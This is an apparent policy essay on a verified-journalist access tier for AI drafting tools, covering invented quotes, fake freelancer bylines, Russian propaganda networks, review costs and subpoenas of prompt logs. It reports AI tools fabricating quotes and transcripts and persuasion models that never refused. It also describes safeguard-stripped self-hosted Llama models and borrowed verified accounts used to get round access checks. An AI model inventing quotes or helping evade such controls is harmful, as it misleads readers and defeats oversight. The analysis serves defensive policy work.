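Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of drafts contain an invented quote and that the first reviewer catches 75% of them. Invented quotes then remain in 0.5% of drafts. If a second reviewer works independently and catches 75% of the rest, the share falls to 0.125%. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only 20%, the share falls to 0.4%.

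| | Share of stories with an invented quote | Per year, at 600 stories a month |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2% | 144 |
| One reviewer | 0.5% | 36 |
| Second reviewer who trusts the first | 0.4% | about 29 |
| Independent second reviewer | 0.125% | 9 |

The newspaper pays for two reviewers and records two approvals either way, so even its managers might not be able to tell the difference.

People do seem to check less carefully when they think someone else has already checked. In 2023 Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had volunteers search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected. Towards the end, the robot began to miss defects. The volunteers who had worked with it found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2, though both groups spent about as long looking. This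 difference is much smaller than the one in the calculation, but the volunteers had no deadline and no senior colleague's approval to overrule.

Two careful reviewers can also miss the same invented quotes. Suppose that three-quarters of the invented quotes contradict the reporter's notes, and that the rest supposedly come from phone calls that left no notes. If both reviewers compare the draft with the notes, the first finds every quote that contradicts them and the second finds nothing more. The share stays at 0.5% even though both reviewers checked every line and neither relied on the other. The second reviewer would do more good by calling two of the people quoted.

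Newsrooms could therefore have one person check every quote against its source and another read the story for sense without knowing whether the first had approved it. A small newspaper may not have two people free near deadline, and for a routine story, one person with the recording might be better than two without it.

### Source links, recordings and a second model

Linking each claim to its source makes checking quicker, provided the model didn't write the source. The Times reporter had a link to the video but seems to have relied on the transcript beside it, which the tool had made up. A link to the whole video also leaves the reviewer with an entire speech to watch. A link to the second at which Poilievre supposedly begins the sentence would have shown within moments that he doesn't say it.

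Reporters should check direct quotes against the recording. A transcript is useful for finding the place, but automatic transcription makes mistakes too, and a missing "not" can reverse what a councillor meant. Reporters who have only handwritten notes could mark which words they wrote down exactly and paraphrase the rest.

Ordinary software can do part of this check without a person or a model. It can extract everything between quotation marks and search for the same words in the cited transcript or web page. It would have flagged Shambaugh's supposed sentences, or at least reported that it couldn't open his blog, which should have been enough warning. It can't check whether a genuine quote is attributed to the right person, so it would probably have let through the Bee's sentence about the accusers.

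A second model can look for invented quotes by comparing each claim in a draft with the source material. Suppose it flags 90% of the drafts that contain an invented quote and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest. Of the newspaper's 600 stories a month, 12 contain an invented quote, so the filter would flag about 40 stories, 11 of them correctly. An editor checking the flagged stories would find an invented quote in more than one in four, compared with one in fifty if she checked every story, which should keep her alert.

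About one of the 560 unflagged stories still contains an invented quote, and an editor who has come to trust the filter may stop reading them. If she does, and still catches only 75% of the invented quotes in the flagged stories, nearly four a month get through, compared with three when she read everything without a filter. If having fewer stories to read makes her more careful and she catches 90%, just over two get through. The filter could therefore make the newspaper more or less accurate, depending on how the editor uses the time it saves.

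The form of the filter's warning matters too. Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people recruited online check factual claims, some with ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true and others with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Both groups were about equally accurate, and those who read explanations worked faster, but they tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong. A newsroom filter would do better to show the draft's sentence beside the matching passage in the notes and let the editor judge.

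## Fake reporters and propaganda sites that run their own models

The reporters who published those invented quotes were real, but other editors have commissioned stories from reporters who didn't exist. A Russian network has also filled hundreds of fake news sites with text from models it apparently runs itself. An invented reporter would have to get past a credential check to use a journalist tier, but propagandists who run their own models don't need that access.

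### Margaux Blanchard and other invented freelancers

On 7 May 2025 the technology magazine Wired published a story under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. According to *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025), the editing raised no suspicion because the writer accepted suggestions and answered notes promptly. But over the next several days, the writer couldn't supply enough information for Wired's payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque.

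A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a person. Wired's staff then examined the details more closely, decided that the story was an AI fabrication and retracted it. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes a statement in which the magazine admitted that the piece had skipped the fact-check and senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

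Business Insider took down two first-person essays by the same writer in August 2025, after the trade magazine Press Gazette asked about them. It then investigated its other contributors. Tobitt counts 38 essays that it eventually removed over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true.

Several editors had turned Blanchard down. Jacob Furedi, who runs the newsletter Dispatch, received a pitch about a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi tried to find out more and grew suspicious, as Joshi describes in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*. To show what a pitch was missing, another editor made up an example of someone to interview, and Blanchard promised to interview that person. A third asked for earlier work and got two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names.

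That third editor admitted he might have believed Blanchard if he had already seen the bylines in well-known publications. Published work is a freelancer's obvious credential, so each story that gets published makes the next one easier to place. Those bylines would also help a freelancer apply for a verified-journalist tier. In July 2025 a developer could have asked Business Insider whether Blanchard had written for it, and an editor there could truthfully have said yes.

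The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, had a similar experience in April 2026 with a column about the gig economy. Kevin Edwards, who edits its opinion section, saw nothing unusual in the column and became suspicious only when the writer's invoice carried a different name. He then found that the social media links in the writer's emails were dead and that the headshot was AI-generated. An editor connected with a company on the writer's résumé had encountered the same scheme but noticed in time. Edwards checked other recent submissions, found more columns from fake authors and pulled three he had planned to run.

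Both newsrooms found out because they had to pay the writer. A tier with an identity check like Daybreak's could be stricter than the newsrooms it serves, because the developer would ask for proof before the first draft rather than after publication. Blanchard would probably have failed that check.

An identity check does much less against a real person who invents interviews. In 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, who edits The Local in Toronto, investigated a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee. People quoted in her earlier articles told him they had never spoken to her, and the Guardian, the design magazine Dwell and two other publications removed her work. Hune-Brown also talked to her on the phone, so a real person was behind the byline, and she may have had a valid passport. Before his investigation, any of those publications could have confirmed that it had published her, but it could not have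 vouched for her interviews without calling the people she quoted.

Those calls would be the best check on a freelancer's application. When editors at The Grind, another Toronto publication, challenged writers whose articles looked machine-made, some gave fake phone numbers for their supposed interviewees, which a call would expose. But a developer's staff would have to make several calls for each applicant, and sources who spoke to a reporter in confidence may not want to hear from a software company.

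A fraudster can also own the publisher. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes the news site Futurism's investigation of a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with fabricated credentials. It later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people", but kept publishing AI-generated stories under an "editorial team" byline or real people's names.

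Such a company would pass most of the checks on an employer. It has real titles, corporate email addresses and real owners who can sign a promise to review every draft. A developer that verified each user would refuse accounts to the 50 personas, but the owners could generate all the stories through their own accounts. The developer's best evidence would come later, from the volume and speed of the stories, which Futurism found too great for the people named on them.

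### Paying someone who is already verified

A deceiver who can't get verified could pay a verified journalist for access to their account. No developer runs a journalist tier, so there are no cases of journalists reselling their accounts in one. The closest evidence comes from the social network X and concerns posting content rather than drafting it.

In *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), DFRLab, a research group that traces online deception, examines 45 campaigns by Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories. Many of the X accounts that posted the stories had verified ID. DFRLab has moderate confidence that some of the accounts' owners were being paid. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, reported separately that the operators paid people directly to post. One American user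 who had shared Storm-1516 stories said a pro-Kremlin figure paid $100 a post.

Under a limit of thirty drafts a day, the network of fifty fake sites would need 34 drafting accounts. If account owners would lend them for $100 a month each, the total would be $3,400 a month, which an intelligence service could easily afford. A hardware key wouldn't prevent this, since an owner could sign in himself, order the drafts and email them to the customer.

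### CopyCop's 300 websites

CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as local newspapers, fact-checkers and political parties, is the best-documented case of propagandists who need no access to a provider's models. The security company Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one network, while DFRLab describes CopyCop as a set of websites that carry stories from Storm-1516 and other operations.

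By June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) had found more than 1,000 fictional author profiles on 120 new CopyCop sites, or about eight per site. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network set up over 300 more websites between January and September 2025, including at least 141 that posed as French news outlets.

Recorded Future thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow, operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. The EU sanctioned him in December 2025. He denies working for a government, and when asked about 139 French-language sites he replied, "I've never heard of those sites", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025).

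The network's operators once used a commercial model. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that helped spread a false story about the Ukrainian president buying luxury yachts. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles word for word from partisan outlets. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, as a line left in one rewritten article revealed. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busiest earlier period. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

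By 2025 the operators had apparently moved to their own servers. Recorded Future concluded that they very likely ran versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. The evidence includes a published article that still contained a model's reply giving a training cutoff date close to Llama's. Dougan had also complained publicly that Western models were no good at amplifying Russian news. OpenAI had no credential rules for news, so such rules could not have prompted the move.

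Most of this machine-written text was filler that made sites look established until their operators needed them. When Recorded Future reported on 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 simply republished rewritten news. Under the definitions used here, that rewriting is mostly conversion of finished stories, so a tier that restricted only drafting might not have covered it.

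The fabrications themselves are few. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found just over 190 since August 2023. That is about six a month, which one person could write without a model. The rate in early 2026 was double that of a year before, and for a few weeks the stories came almost daily, but a small staff could write even that many. Many of the stories also depend on fake videos and forged documents. In October, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported on a Russian campaign that used deepfakes of celebrities before the American midterm elections. A limit on drafting text would not have affected those videos.

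### How many people the stories reached

DFRLab measured the audience on X for 15 of the 45 Armenian campaigns. Their 475 posts drew 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and replies, or about one per 850 views. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these figures don't show how many people read the articles. The operators' own numbers are no more reliable. Babel's *Bloomberg: Russia creates network of fake websites to influence AI chatbots* describes leaked documents that list about 86 million views for one Storm-1516 story, but the people who wrote them may have wanted to impress whoever was paying.

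Some stories did spread. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when explaining why he opposed further aid to Ukraine. Recorded Future rates CopyCop's stories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads, from one to six. The stories routinely reach three or four, and have reached five.

More than half of the Armenian stories that DFRLab analysed appeared first in established Turkish outlets. Storm-1516's accounts then cited the stories as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no sign that the outlets shared an operator and did not establish that they knowingly took part. An outlet with real staff and real readers would have a good claim to join a journalist tier, so a false story could reach the public through the tier's own members.

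### Whether a weaker model is good enough

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but that gap hardly matters for writing a 600-word false story about a car park. The Llama models that Recorded Future identified have eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and they were good enough to fill hundreds of websites.

Weaker models do cause problems for the people who run them. Recorded Future thinks removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and that this led CopyCop to publish articles with the model's notes still attached. In 2026 DFRLab found Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian sentences on three of the fake sites, probably left by an automated translation process. A better model would presumably have made fewer such mistakes. Most readers won't notice these mistakes, but investigators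 use them to connect sites.

A stronger model might also write more persuasively. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven closed models. In August 2025, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges, while others watched a campaign video arguing the same side. Compared with a group that saw neither, the chat raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video tested in an earlier study.

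A similar earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the model and campaign advertisements, so newer models seem to persuade better. None of the four models tested in August ever refused the task. The most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4, moved opinion on tuition by 22.4 points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, moved it by 18.8.

This is good evidence about chatbots but much weaker evidence about news. The models wrote a median of 614 words, about the length of the council story, but spread them over a conversation and could answer each person's objections, which a printed story can't do. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards, and didn't test whether people believed a false report. Arguing with someone in a chat isn't drafting news, so a tier for news drafting wouldn't restrict this kind of persuasion.

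### Would the tier burden only honest people?

The displacement argument against a tier starts from cases like CopyCop. Determined deceivers can get fluent text that is good enough for their purposes without passing verification, while honest users can't avoid its demands. The tier would therefore burden honest users and barely affect the people it was meant to stop.

Very strong evidence supports the claim that deceivers can get text elsewhere. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (October 2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models modified to weaken their safeguards. The unmodified models complied with only 19.2% of unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation, while the modified ones complied with far more. An interviewee told WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, that a laptop costing about $400 can run such a model.

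It is less certain that downloaded models write well enough for this work, because some deceivers still choose closed ones. The operators that Anthropic caught using Claude for fabricated news sites risked a ban even though they could have downloaded a model for free. They must have found Claude better or more convenient. But Claude also cost them very little, and people often pick the slightly better of two cheap tools, so their choice doesn't show that they would have stopped if Anthropic had turned them away.

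The strict version, which closes news drafting to the public, burdens honest users heavily by taking away a tool that CopyCop doesn't need, while a limit on volume burdens them only slightly. The argument is therefore much stronger against the strict version than against checking the identity of people who request hundreds of stories.

Supporters of a tier can reply that most people who misuse a model aren't determined. A reporter at 404 Media hired a freelancer to build an automated site, powered by ChatGPT, that copied other people's journalism. It cost him $365.63 and published 53 articles in a day. Under the strict version, the freelancer would have had to find another model. That would be a small obstacle for the freelancer, but it might stop somebody who only wanted to embarrass a councillor with a fake story that afternoon.

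How much this helps depends on whether one counts deceivers or false stories. Suppose ten professional operators publish 500 false stories a day each, while 90 casual users publish five each. A tier that stops 72 of the casual users and none of the professionals would stop 72% of the deceivers but less than 7% of the stories. That might still be worthwhile, because hardly anyone reads most of the professionals' output, and a single false story in a small town can reach everybody it concerns.

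Some people who publish false news for money are harder to classify. In March 2026, DFRLab described a network of YouTube channels that drew nearly two billion views with AI-written scripts and fabricated headlines about the war in Ukraine. People who want only advertising revenue may quit when costs rise, but a network with that many views could easily afford a server to run its own model.

A second reply is that better models let propagandists produce more. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week between April and November 2023. The comparison is rough, since the agency's staff wrote posts and ran fake personas while DC Weekly copied or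 rewrote other people's articles, but it suggests that models save a great deal of labour.

Scale could also make a lie more believable. People tend to believe a claim more when they hear it repeatedly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that propagandists will use models to reword one message for many accounts. Propagandists gain both advantages simply by having a model. DC Weekly's output grew with GPT-3, and any current open-weight model of moderate size can rewrite an article as well as GPT-3 could. An access tier can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

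The strongest reply is that accounts leave evidence. When DC Weekly's operators used GPT-3, their requests went through OpenAI's service. Notes left in the published articles show that they asked for a cynical tone about NATO and stories that favoured Republicans. OpenAI's staff could in principle have spotted the pattern and closed the account. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* quotes a researcher making the same point about criminals' tools built on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He said the company might recognise the instructions and cut off access, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game.

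Developers can learn about deceivers who use closed models, which is a reason to keep them there, but a strict tier would drive them away. If Anthropic turned away everyone without a press card, the operators it now catches would move to models on their own servers, and its staff would learn nothing more about them. Investigators would then have to rely on mistakes in the published articles. Developers' reports can't show how many operators have already moved, because they cover only the accounts the developers have caught.

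A limit on volume would lose less of this evidence. Small users would stay on the ordinary service, where the developer can see their requests, and anyone who wanted a thousand stories a day would have to give a name. CopyCop's operators would presumably refuse and keep using Llama. A commercial firm that sells fake news sites to clients might find running its own models too much trouble, and it would then have to use a real person's identity or pay for 34 borrowed identities.

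## What enrolment and review would cost a newsroom

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each one. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. A journalist checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

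*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes this system as part of an attempt to find out what human checking costs. Trattner says he is not a neutral observer. VG's owner, Schibsted Media, and the regional daily Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs in Bergen, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a third newspaper he consulted. None of the three organisations had timed its checks, so the figures he collected are estimates from people who run the systems.

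If VG's own rejection rate is close to the average, the second model rejects about 33 suggestions a day as bad or doubtful, and this takes almost no staff time. It's unclear how many of those were bad, or how many bad ones got through. A headline is also much easier to judge than a 600-word story, so we can't infer much about news drafts from the one-in-six figure.

### Twenty summaries a day

Bergens Tidende's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper doesn't currently allow AI to write them, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor looks at it.

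The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes for the check, and that the editor adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. An editor would have to look at that version too, presumably for about as long, so a fair comparison counts the editor's time on both sides:

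| For 20 summaries | Machine-written | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters' time | about 2 to 40 minutes | 60 to 100 minutes |
| Editors' time | 20 to 40 minutes | 20 to 40 minutes (assumed) |
| Total | about 22 to 80 minutes | 80 to 140 minutes |

The model saves the newspaper between 20 minutes and a little over an hour and a half a day. Counting the editor's time only when the model is used would be misleading. At the slow end, the model would appear slower than writing by hand, taking two minutes of the reporter's time and two of the editor's, compared with three minutes by hand.

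The development editor also guesses that one short version in ten, or two a day, needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or because it misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. Even if a reporter threw both away and spent five minutes rewriting each, the newspaper would lose only ten minutes a day of the time saved. The editor told Trattner that hallucinations almost never occur, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

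### Why the reporter's check is cheap

Checking a sentence means finding out what is true and then comparing the sentence with it. A reporter who has just written the story has already done the first step, so she only has to compare, while anyone else has to do both.

Office workers often have to do both, and two surveys that Trattner cites suggest that this takes a lot of time. In one, which covered 3,200 AI users at large companies, rework took up almost two-fifths of the time that AI had saved. In the other, of 1,150 American employees, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Both surveys rely on people's own reports and mostly concern longer documents than a news summary, so who does the checking doesn't explain all of the gap between those offices and Bergens Tidende.

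Schibsted's own AI staff are less positive than the Bergen editor. One of them told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner thinks both can be right, either because summarising one finished text produces fewer errors or because a checker who knows the text spots them faster, but he can't tell which explanation is correct.

Fjell-Ljom, a small paper in the town of Røros, has had more trouble with a similar task. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), written with the paper's development editor, reports on AI trials covering more than a hundred stories since January. When staff asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, it several times included quotes, although the minutes contained none. Having the model check the quotes in its answer reduced the problem. A summary of minutes is harder to check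 than a summary of a finished story because the person checking it may not have been at the meeting.

Cleveland's Plain Dealer has tried to keep checking quick even for full AI drafts. Reporters there send their notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into a story. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the specialist and the reporter then both verify the story, paying particular attention to quotes, which the model gets wrong most often. The editor in charge says that reporters produce as many stories as before, have gained a day a week for reporting in the field, and that no errors have reached publication.

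If that is right, the time saved covers the specialist's salary once five reporters each gain a day. But four current and former Plain Dealer journalists told Business Report (2026) anonymously that the growing reliance on AI had damaged editorial quality, and one said the AI stories had minimal guardrails. Chris Quinn, the paper's editor, replied that a reporter and an editor review each story.

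The reporter's check is also quick only if a reporter gathered the material. Some stories from the Cleveland desk start with a press release or meeting transcript that somebody forwarded, so nobody on the staff knows more about the subject than the document contains. The British regional publisher Newsquest employs people for stories like these. Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'* reported that they turned press releases into stories, checked that the facts and quotes were correct, and spent half a day a week on AI training. For 36 people, that training takes 18 working days a week, or the time of three to four full-time reporters.

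### Nine minutes a story

Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that a single reporter at Quartz, an American business site, had published at least 52 articles on 8 October, apparently relying heavily on AI. The articles covered subjects from dog breeds to the energy sector, and Waugh put the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's articles were rewrites of other outlets' work.

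Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves just over nine minutes per article to choose the subject, run the model, check the result and publish it.

For comparison, a full draft of the council story might contain 25 factual claims, including the 7–4 vote, the price, the councillors' names and what each of them said. If an editor who wasn't at the meeting needs 90 seconds to check each claim, the whole draft takes 37.5 minutes. The number of claims and the time per claim are assumptions, and a phone call to a councillor could easily take longer. In nine minutes the editor would check six claims. Checking 52 such drafts would take more than 32 hours.

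That comparison is a little unfair to Quartz. Its articles average under 400 words, so each might contain 16 claims, and a rewriter has the original article open. At 30 seconds a claim, the check would take eight minutes, leaving the reporter one minute for the rest of the work. Even then, the check would only confirm that the rewrite matches the original, which may be wrong.

People can keep up a fast pace for a while. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune who writes with AI, told Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* that he makes the final judgment on every word and checks numbers and quotes at "hyper-speed". He is used to the pace because he edited dozens of stories a day before AI existed, but he admits that his brain sometimes gets tired. A developer that sees 52 approvals a day from one account should at least ask how the reviewer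 managed it.

### Three budgets

No developer has published a price for a verified-journalist tier, so any budget has to start from assumptions. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its tier for security professionals, lists neither a fee nor a processing time. The budgets below assume that journalists would pay no fee beyond the subscription they already have, and also that:

- a national newsroom has 150 users and publishes 600 machine drafts a month, a local paper has five users and publishes 60, and a freelancer publishes eight;
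- an hour of work costs $40, including the freelancer's own;
- an editor spends 37.5 minutes reviewing each draft at the two newspapers, while the freelancer, who did the reporting, needs 30 seconds a claim, or 12.5 minutes;
- recording who reviewed a draft and what changed takes two minutes;
- each user buys two security keys at $30 each, so that losing one doesn't end their access;
- approval takes two weeks, and everyone loses access for one further day during the year;
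- without the tool, each story takes half an hour longer.

A model might save roughly half an hour per story, even after review. If writing a story by hand takes an hour and editing it takes 15 minutes, the total is 75 minutes. Requesting a machine draft might take ten minutes and reviewing it about 38, for a total of about 48 minutes.

| First-year cost | National newsroom | Five-person paper | Freelancer |
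|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of status | 45 hours | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| Administration | 250 hours | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| Waiting for approval | 144 hours | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| Review | 4,500 hours | 450 hours | 20 hours |
| Records | 240 hours | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| One day without access | 14 hours | 1 hour | half an hour |
| Security keys | $9,000 | $300 | $60 |
| Total | about $217,000 | about $21,000 | about $1,500 |

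The hours for proof and administration are guesses too. They cover gathering documents, passing identity checks, adding new staff and removing people who leave. This work doesn't shrink in proportion to the newsroom, so excluding review, the tier costs the national newsroom about $245 per user, the local paper about $640 and the freelancer about $720. Six hours is probably too low for the freelancer if he has to persuade a client to vouch for him, since many schemes recognise only organisations.

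Review makes up more than four-fifths of each newspaper's total cost. The national newsroom would need two and a half full-time editors for it, and the local paper somebody for nearly nine hours a week. Much of this cost isn't due to the tier, though. A newspaper that already checks every claim in its machine drafts would pay nothing extra for review. One that now spends ten minutes on each draft would pay for another 27.5 minutes.

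The tier's definition of review matters more to the local paper than any fee would. If the developer requires a second person to check each draft, the paper spends 450 hours a year on review. If the reporter who attended the meeting may do it, at 12.5 minutes a draft, the paper spends 150 hours and saves $12,000. The reporter's check may not be as good, because people can miss errors in material they know well. A sensible compromise might require a second person only for stories that accuse someone of wrongdoing.

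The freelancer can check his own draft, but his client's editor decides whether to publish it, so the editor's review is the one that counts. The freelancer would need the client to tell him what it checked. An editor who buys one court report a month has little reason to fill in somebody else's form, and three clients might each keep records differently.

Whether enrolment is worth the cost depends on which version of the tier a developer offers. The strict version closes news drafting to everyone else, so a newspaper has to enrol to keep the half-hour saving. Enrolment covers its cost as long as the model saves about six minutes a story after review, or ten for the freelancer. The other version leaves drafting open and gives verified journalists extra abilities. A standard account then saves them the same half-hour with no proof, keys or records, so a small paper would enrol only if it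 badly wanted the extras.

The timing of a day without access matters far more than its length. The table makes the day look trivial because it spreads the work evenly. A national newsroom that loses its account at five o'clock can move people from other desks, but the five-person paper may have to print a shorter council story or none. A freelancer who misses a deadline can lose the fee and perhaps the client. Developers could reduce this risk at little expense by giving notice before they suspend a verified newsroom, unless someone appears to have stolen the account. Newsrooms could reduce it by having reporters continue to write some stories themselves.

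### Prompts with a name on them

One cost doesn't fit in the table. Suppose a council official gives the reporter a confidential valuation while she is covering the car park sale. It shows that the council is selling the land for far less than it is worth. She uploads the document and asks the model for a draft.

The developer now holds the valuation, her instructions and the time she sent them. Because her account is verified, it also has her legal name and the name of her newspaper, whereas an ordinary account might have given it only an email address. The newspaper separately holds the tier's review records, which show who worked on the story and when. Both sets of records would help anyone trying to identify the official.

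American prosecutors have been looking for such records. In July 2026 the government tried to find out who had talked to the New York Times about the jet that Qatar gave to President Trump. Tucker and Noveck (2026), in *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives*, report that it subpoenaed the phone records of several reporters. Two of the subpoenas covered records going back to 1 January, although the articles dated from July. The targets included two reporters' spouses and one reporter's mother, according to CBS News' *New York Times moves to quash subpoenas for phone records of reporters*. The newspaper's lawyers complained that the journalists had received no advance notice.

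A judge froze the phone-record subpoenas while he considered the newspaper's challenge. The government had also ordered three of the reporters to testify about their sources, but it withdrew those orders on 23 July after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

Freelancers usually can't afford the kind of legal fight the Times could. In February the Justice Department subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelancer who had co-written a Times story about a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea, for his testimony and two years of notes. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* reports that the Times is paying for his defence. Cole wrote that independent journalists "have few resources to fight the government". He was still contesting the subpoena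 in November. *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026), a supporting brief from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that the demand is overbroad.

If a lawyer spent 40 hours opposing one subpoena, at an assumed $400 an hour, the bill would be $16,000, about five times what the five-person paper would spend on everything in the tier except review. Most local papers will never receive such a subpoena, so the average cost per paper is small, but the bill could ruin a paper that does receive one.

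American law gives journalists some protection against being forced to give evidence, but that protection is weakest where prosecutors are most likely to compel them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter’s Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from giving evidence to a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. Many lower courts recognise a limited right to protect sources in other proceedings. Most states have shield laws, but Congress has never passed a federal one.

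A third party's records aren't much safer. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to protect New York Times reporters' phone records, which their telephone companies held, from a grand jury subpoena. The judges said their ruling was limited to the facts of that case, in which a leak had warned two organisations that the government was about to freeze their assets. But prompts can reveal more than phone records, which show only that two people spoke, because a prompt can contain everything one of them said.

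Private litigants can ask for sources too. In *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, Stern (2026) describes a scientist who subpoenaed a journalist to identify her sources. Stern urges the Supreme Court to take the case.

### Court orders for chat logs

Courts have already made OpenAI hand over its users' conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Some of the plaintiffs are news organisations, which have a legitimate interest in whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles but also have reporters who use it. In March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce tens of millions of logs to news organisations and authors (Schliep, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*).

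A log still contains what the user typed after account names are removed. If the reporter pasted in a valuation that only four officials had seen, the document alone would narrow the search for the source. But the risk to any one conversation was low. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the January order covered a 1% sample and excluded temporary and deleted chats. The plaintiffs also wanted evidence about OpenAI, not about journalists' sources.

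A New York state judge ruled the other way in June 2026. A company suing its former president had subpoenaed OpenAI for his ChatGPT records, and the judge blocked the subpoena. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) explains that the defendant was representing himself and that the judge treated his chats as protected legal preparation. The company planned to appeal. The ruling offers little reassurance to reporters, since they are preparing stories rather than lawsuits.

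David Bodney, a media lawyer interviewed in the Howard Center's *Could journalists' AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, thinks a reporter has a better chance of protecting her prompts in somebody else's lawsuit than when she is defending a libel claim. Prompts can show what she intended. If she had asked the model to "make the council leader look corrupt" and he sued, his lawyers would read that request to the jury. Prompts can also help her defence, for instance if they show that she asked the model to include the leader's reply.

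### Protections and their limits

The most obvious protection is for the developer not to keep the prompts. Some companies offer business customers zero data retention, which means they store neither prompts nor answers. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said in a notice, which Willison reproduces, that the order didn't affect customers with zero retention because there was nothing to preserve. The order also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, but it covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, which freelancers and small papers are more likely to use.

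A tier makes zero retention harder to get because the developer wants to see what its approved users are doing, in case one of them is running a fake news site. OpenAI handles zero retention separately from Daybreak approval and doesn't include it by default. For journalists, a developer could scan requests for signs of mass production as they arrive and keep only the counts. Both sides would then have less evidence if the developer later accused a newspaper of abuse.

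Short retention is a weaker substitute. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, it can't produce them for a subpoena that arrives in the third month, unless a court has already ordered it to keep them. Newsrooms can set similar limits for their own records, but Bodney advises them to be consistent. A newspaper might keep notes for as long as someone can sue over a story, which he suggests could be a year or two. Deleting them after the council leader's lawyer sends a threatening letter would look like destroying evidence.

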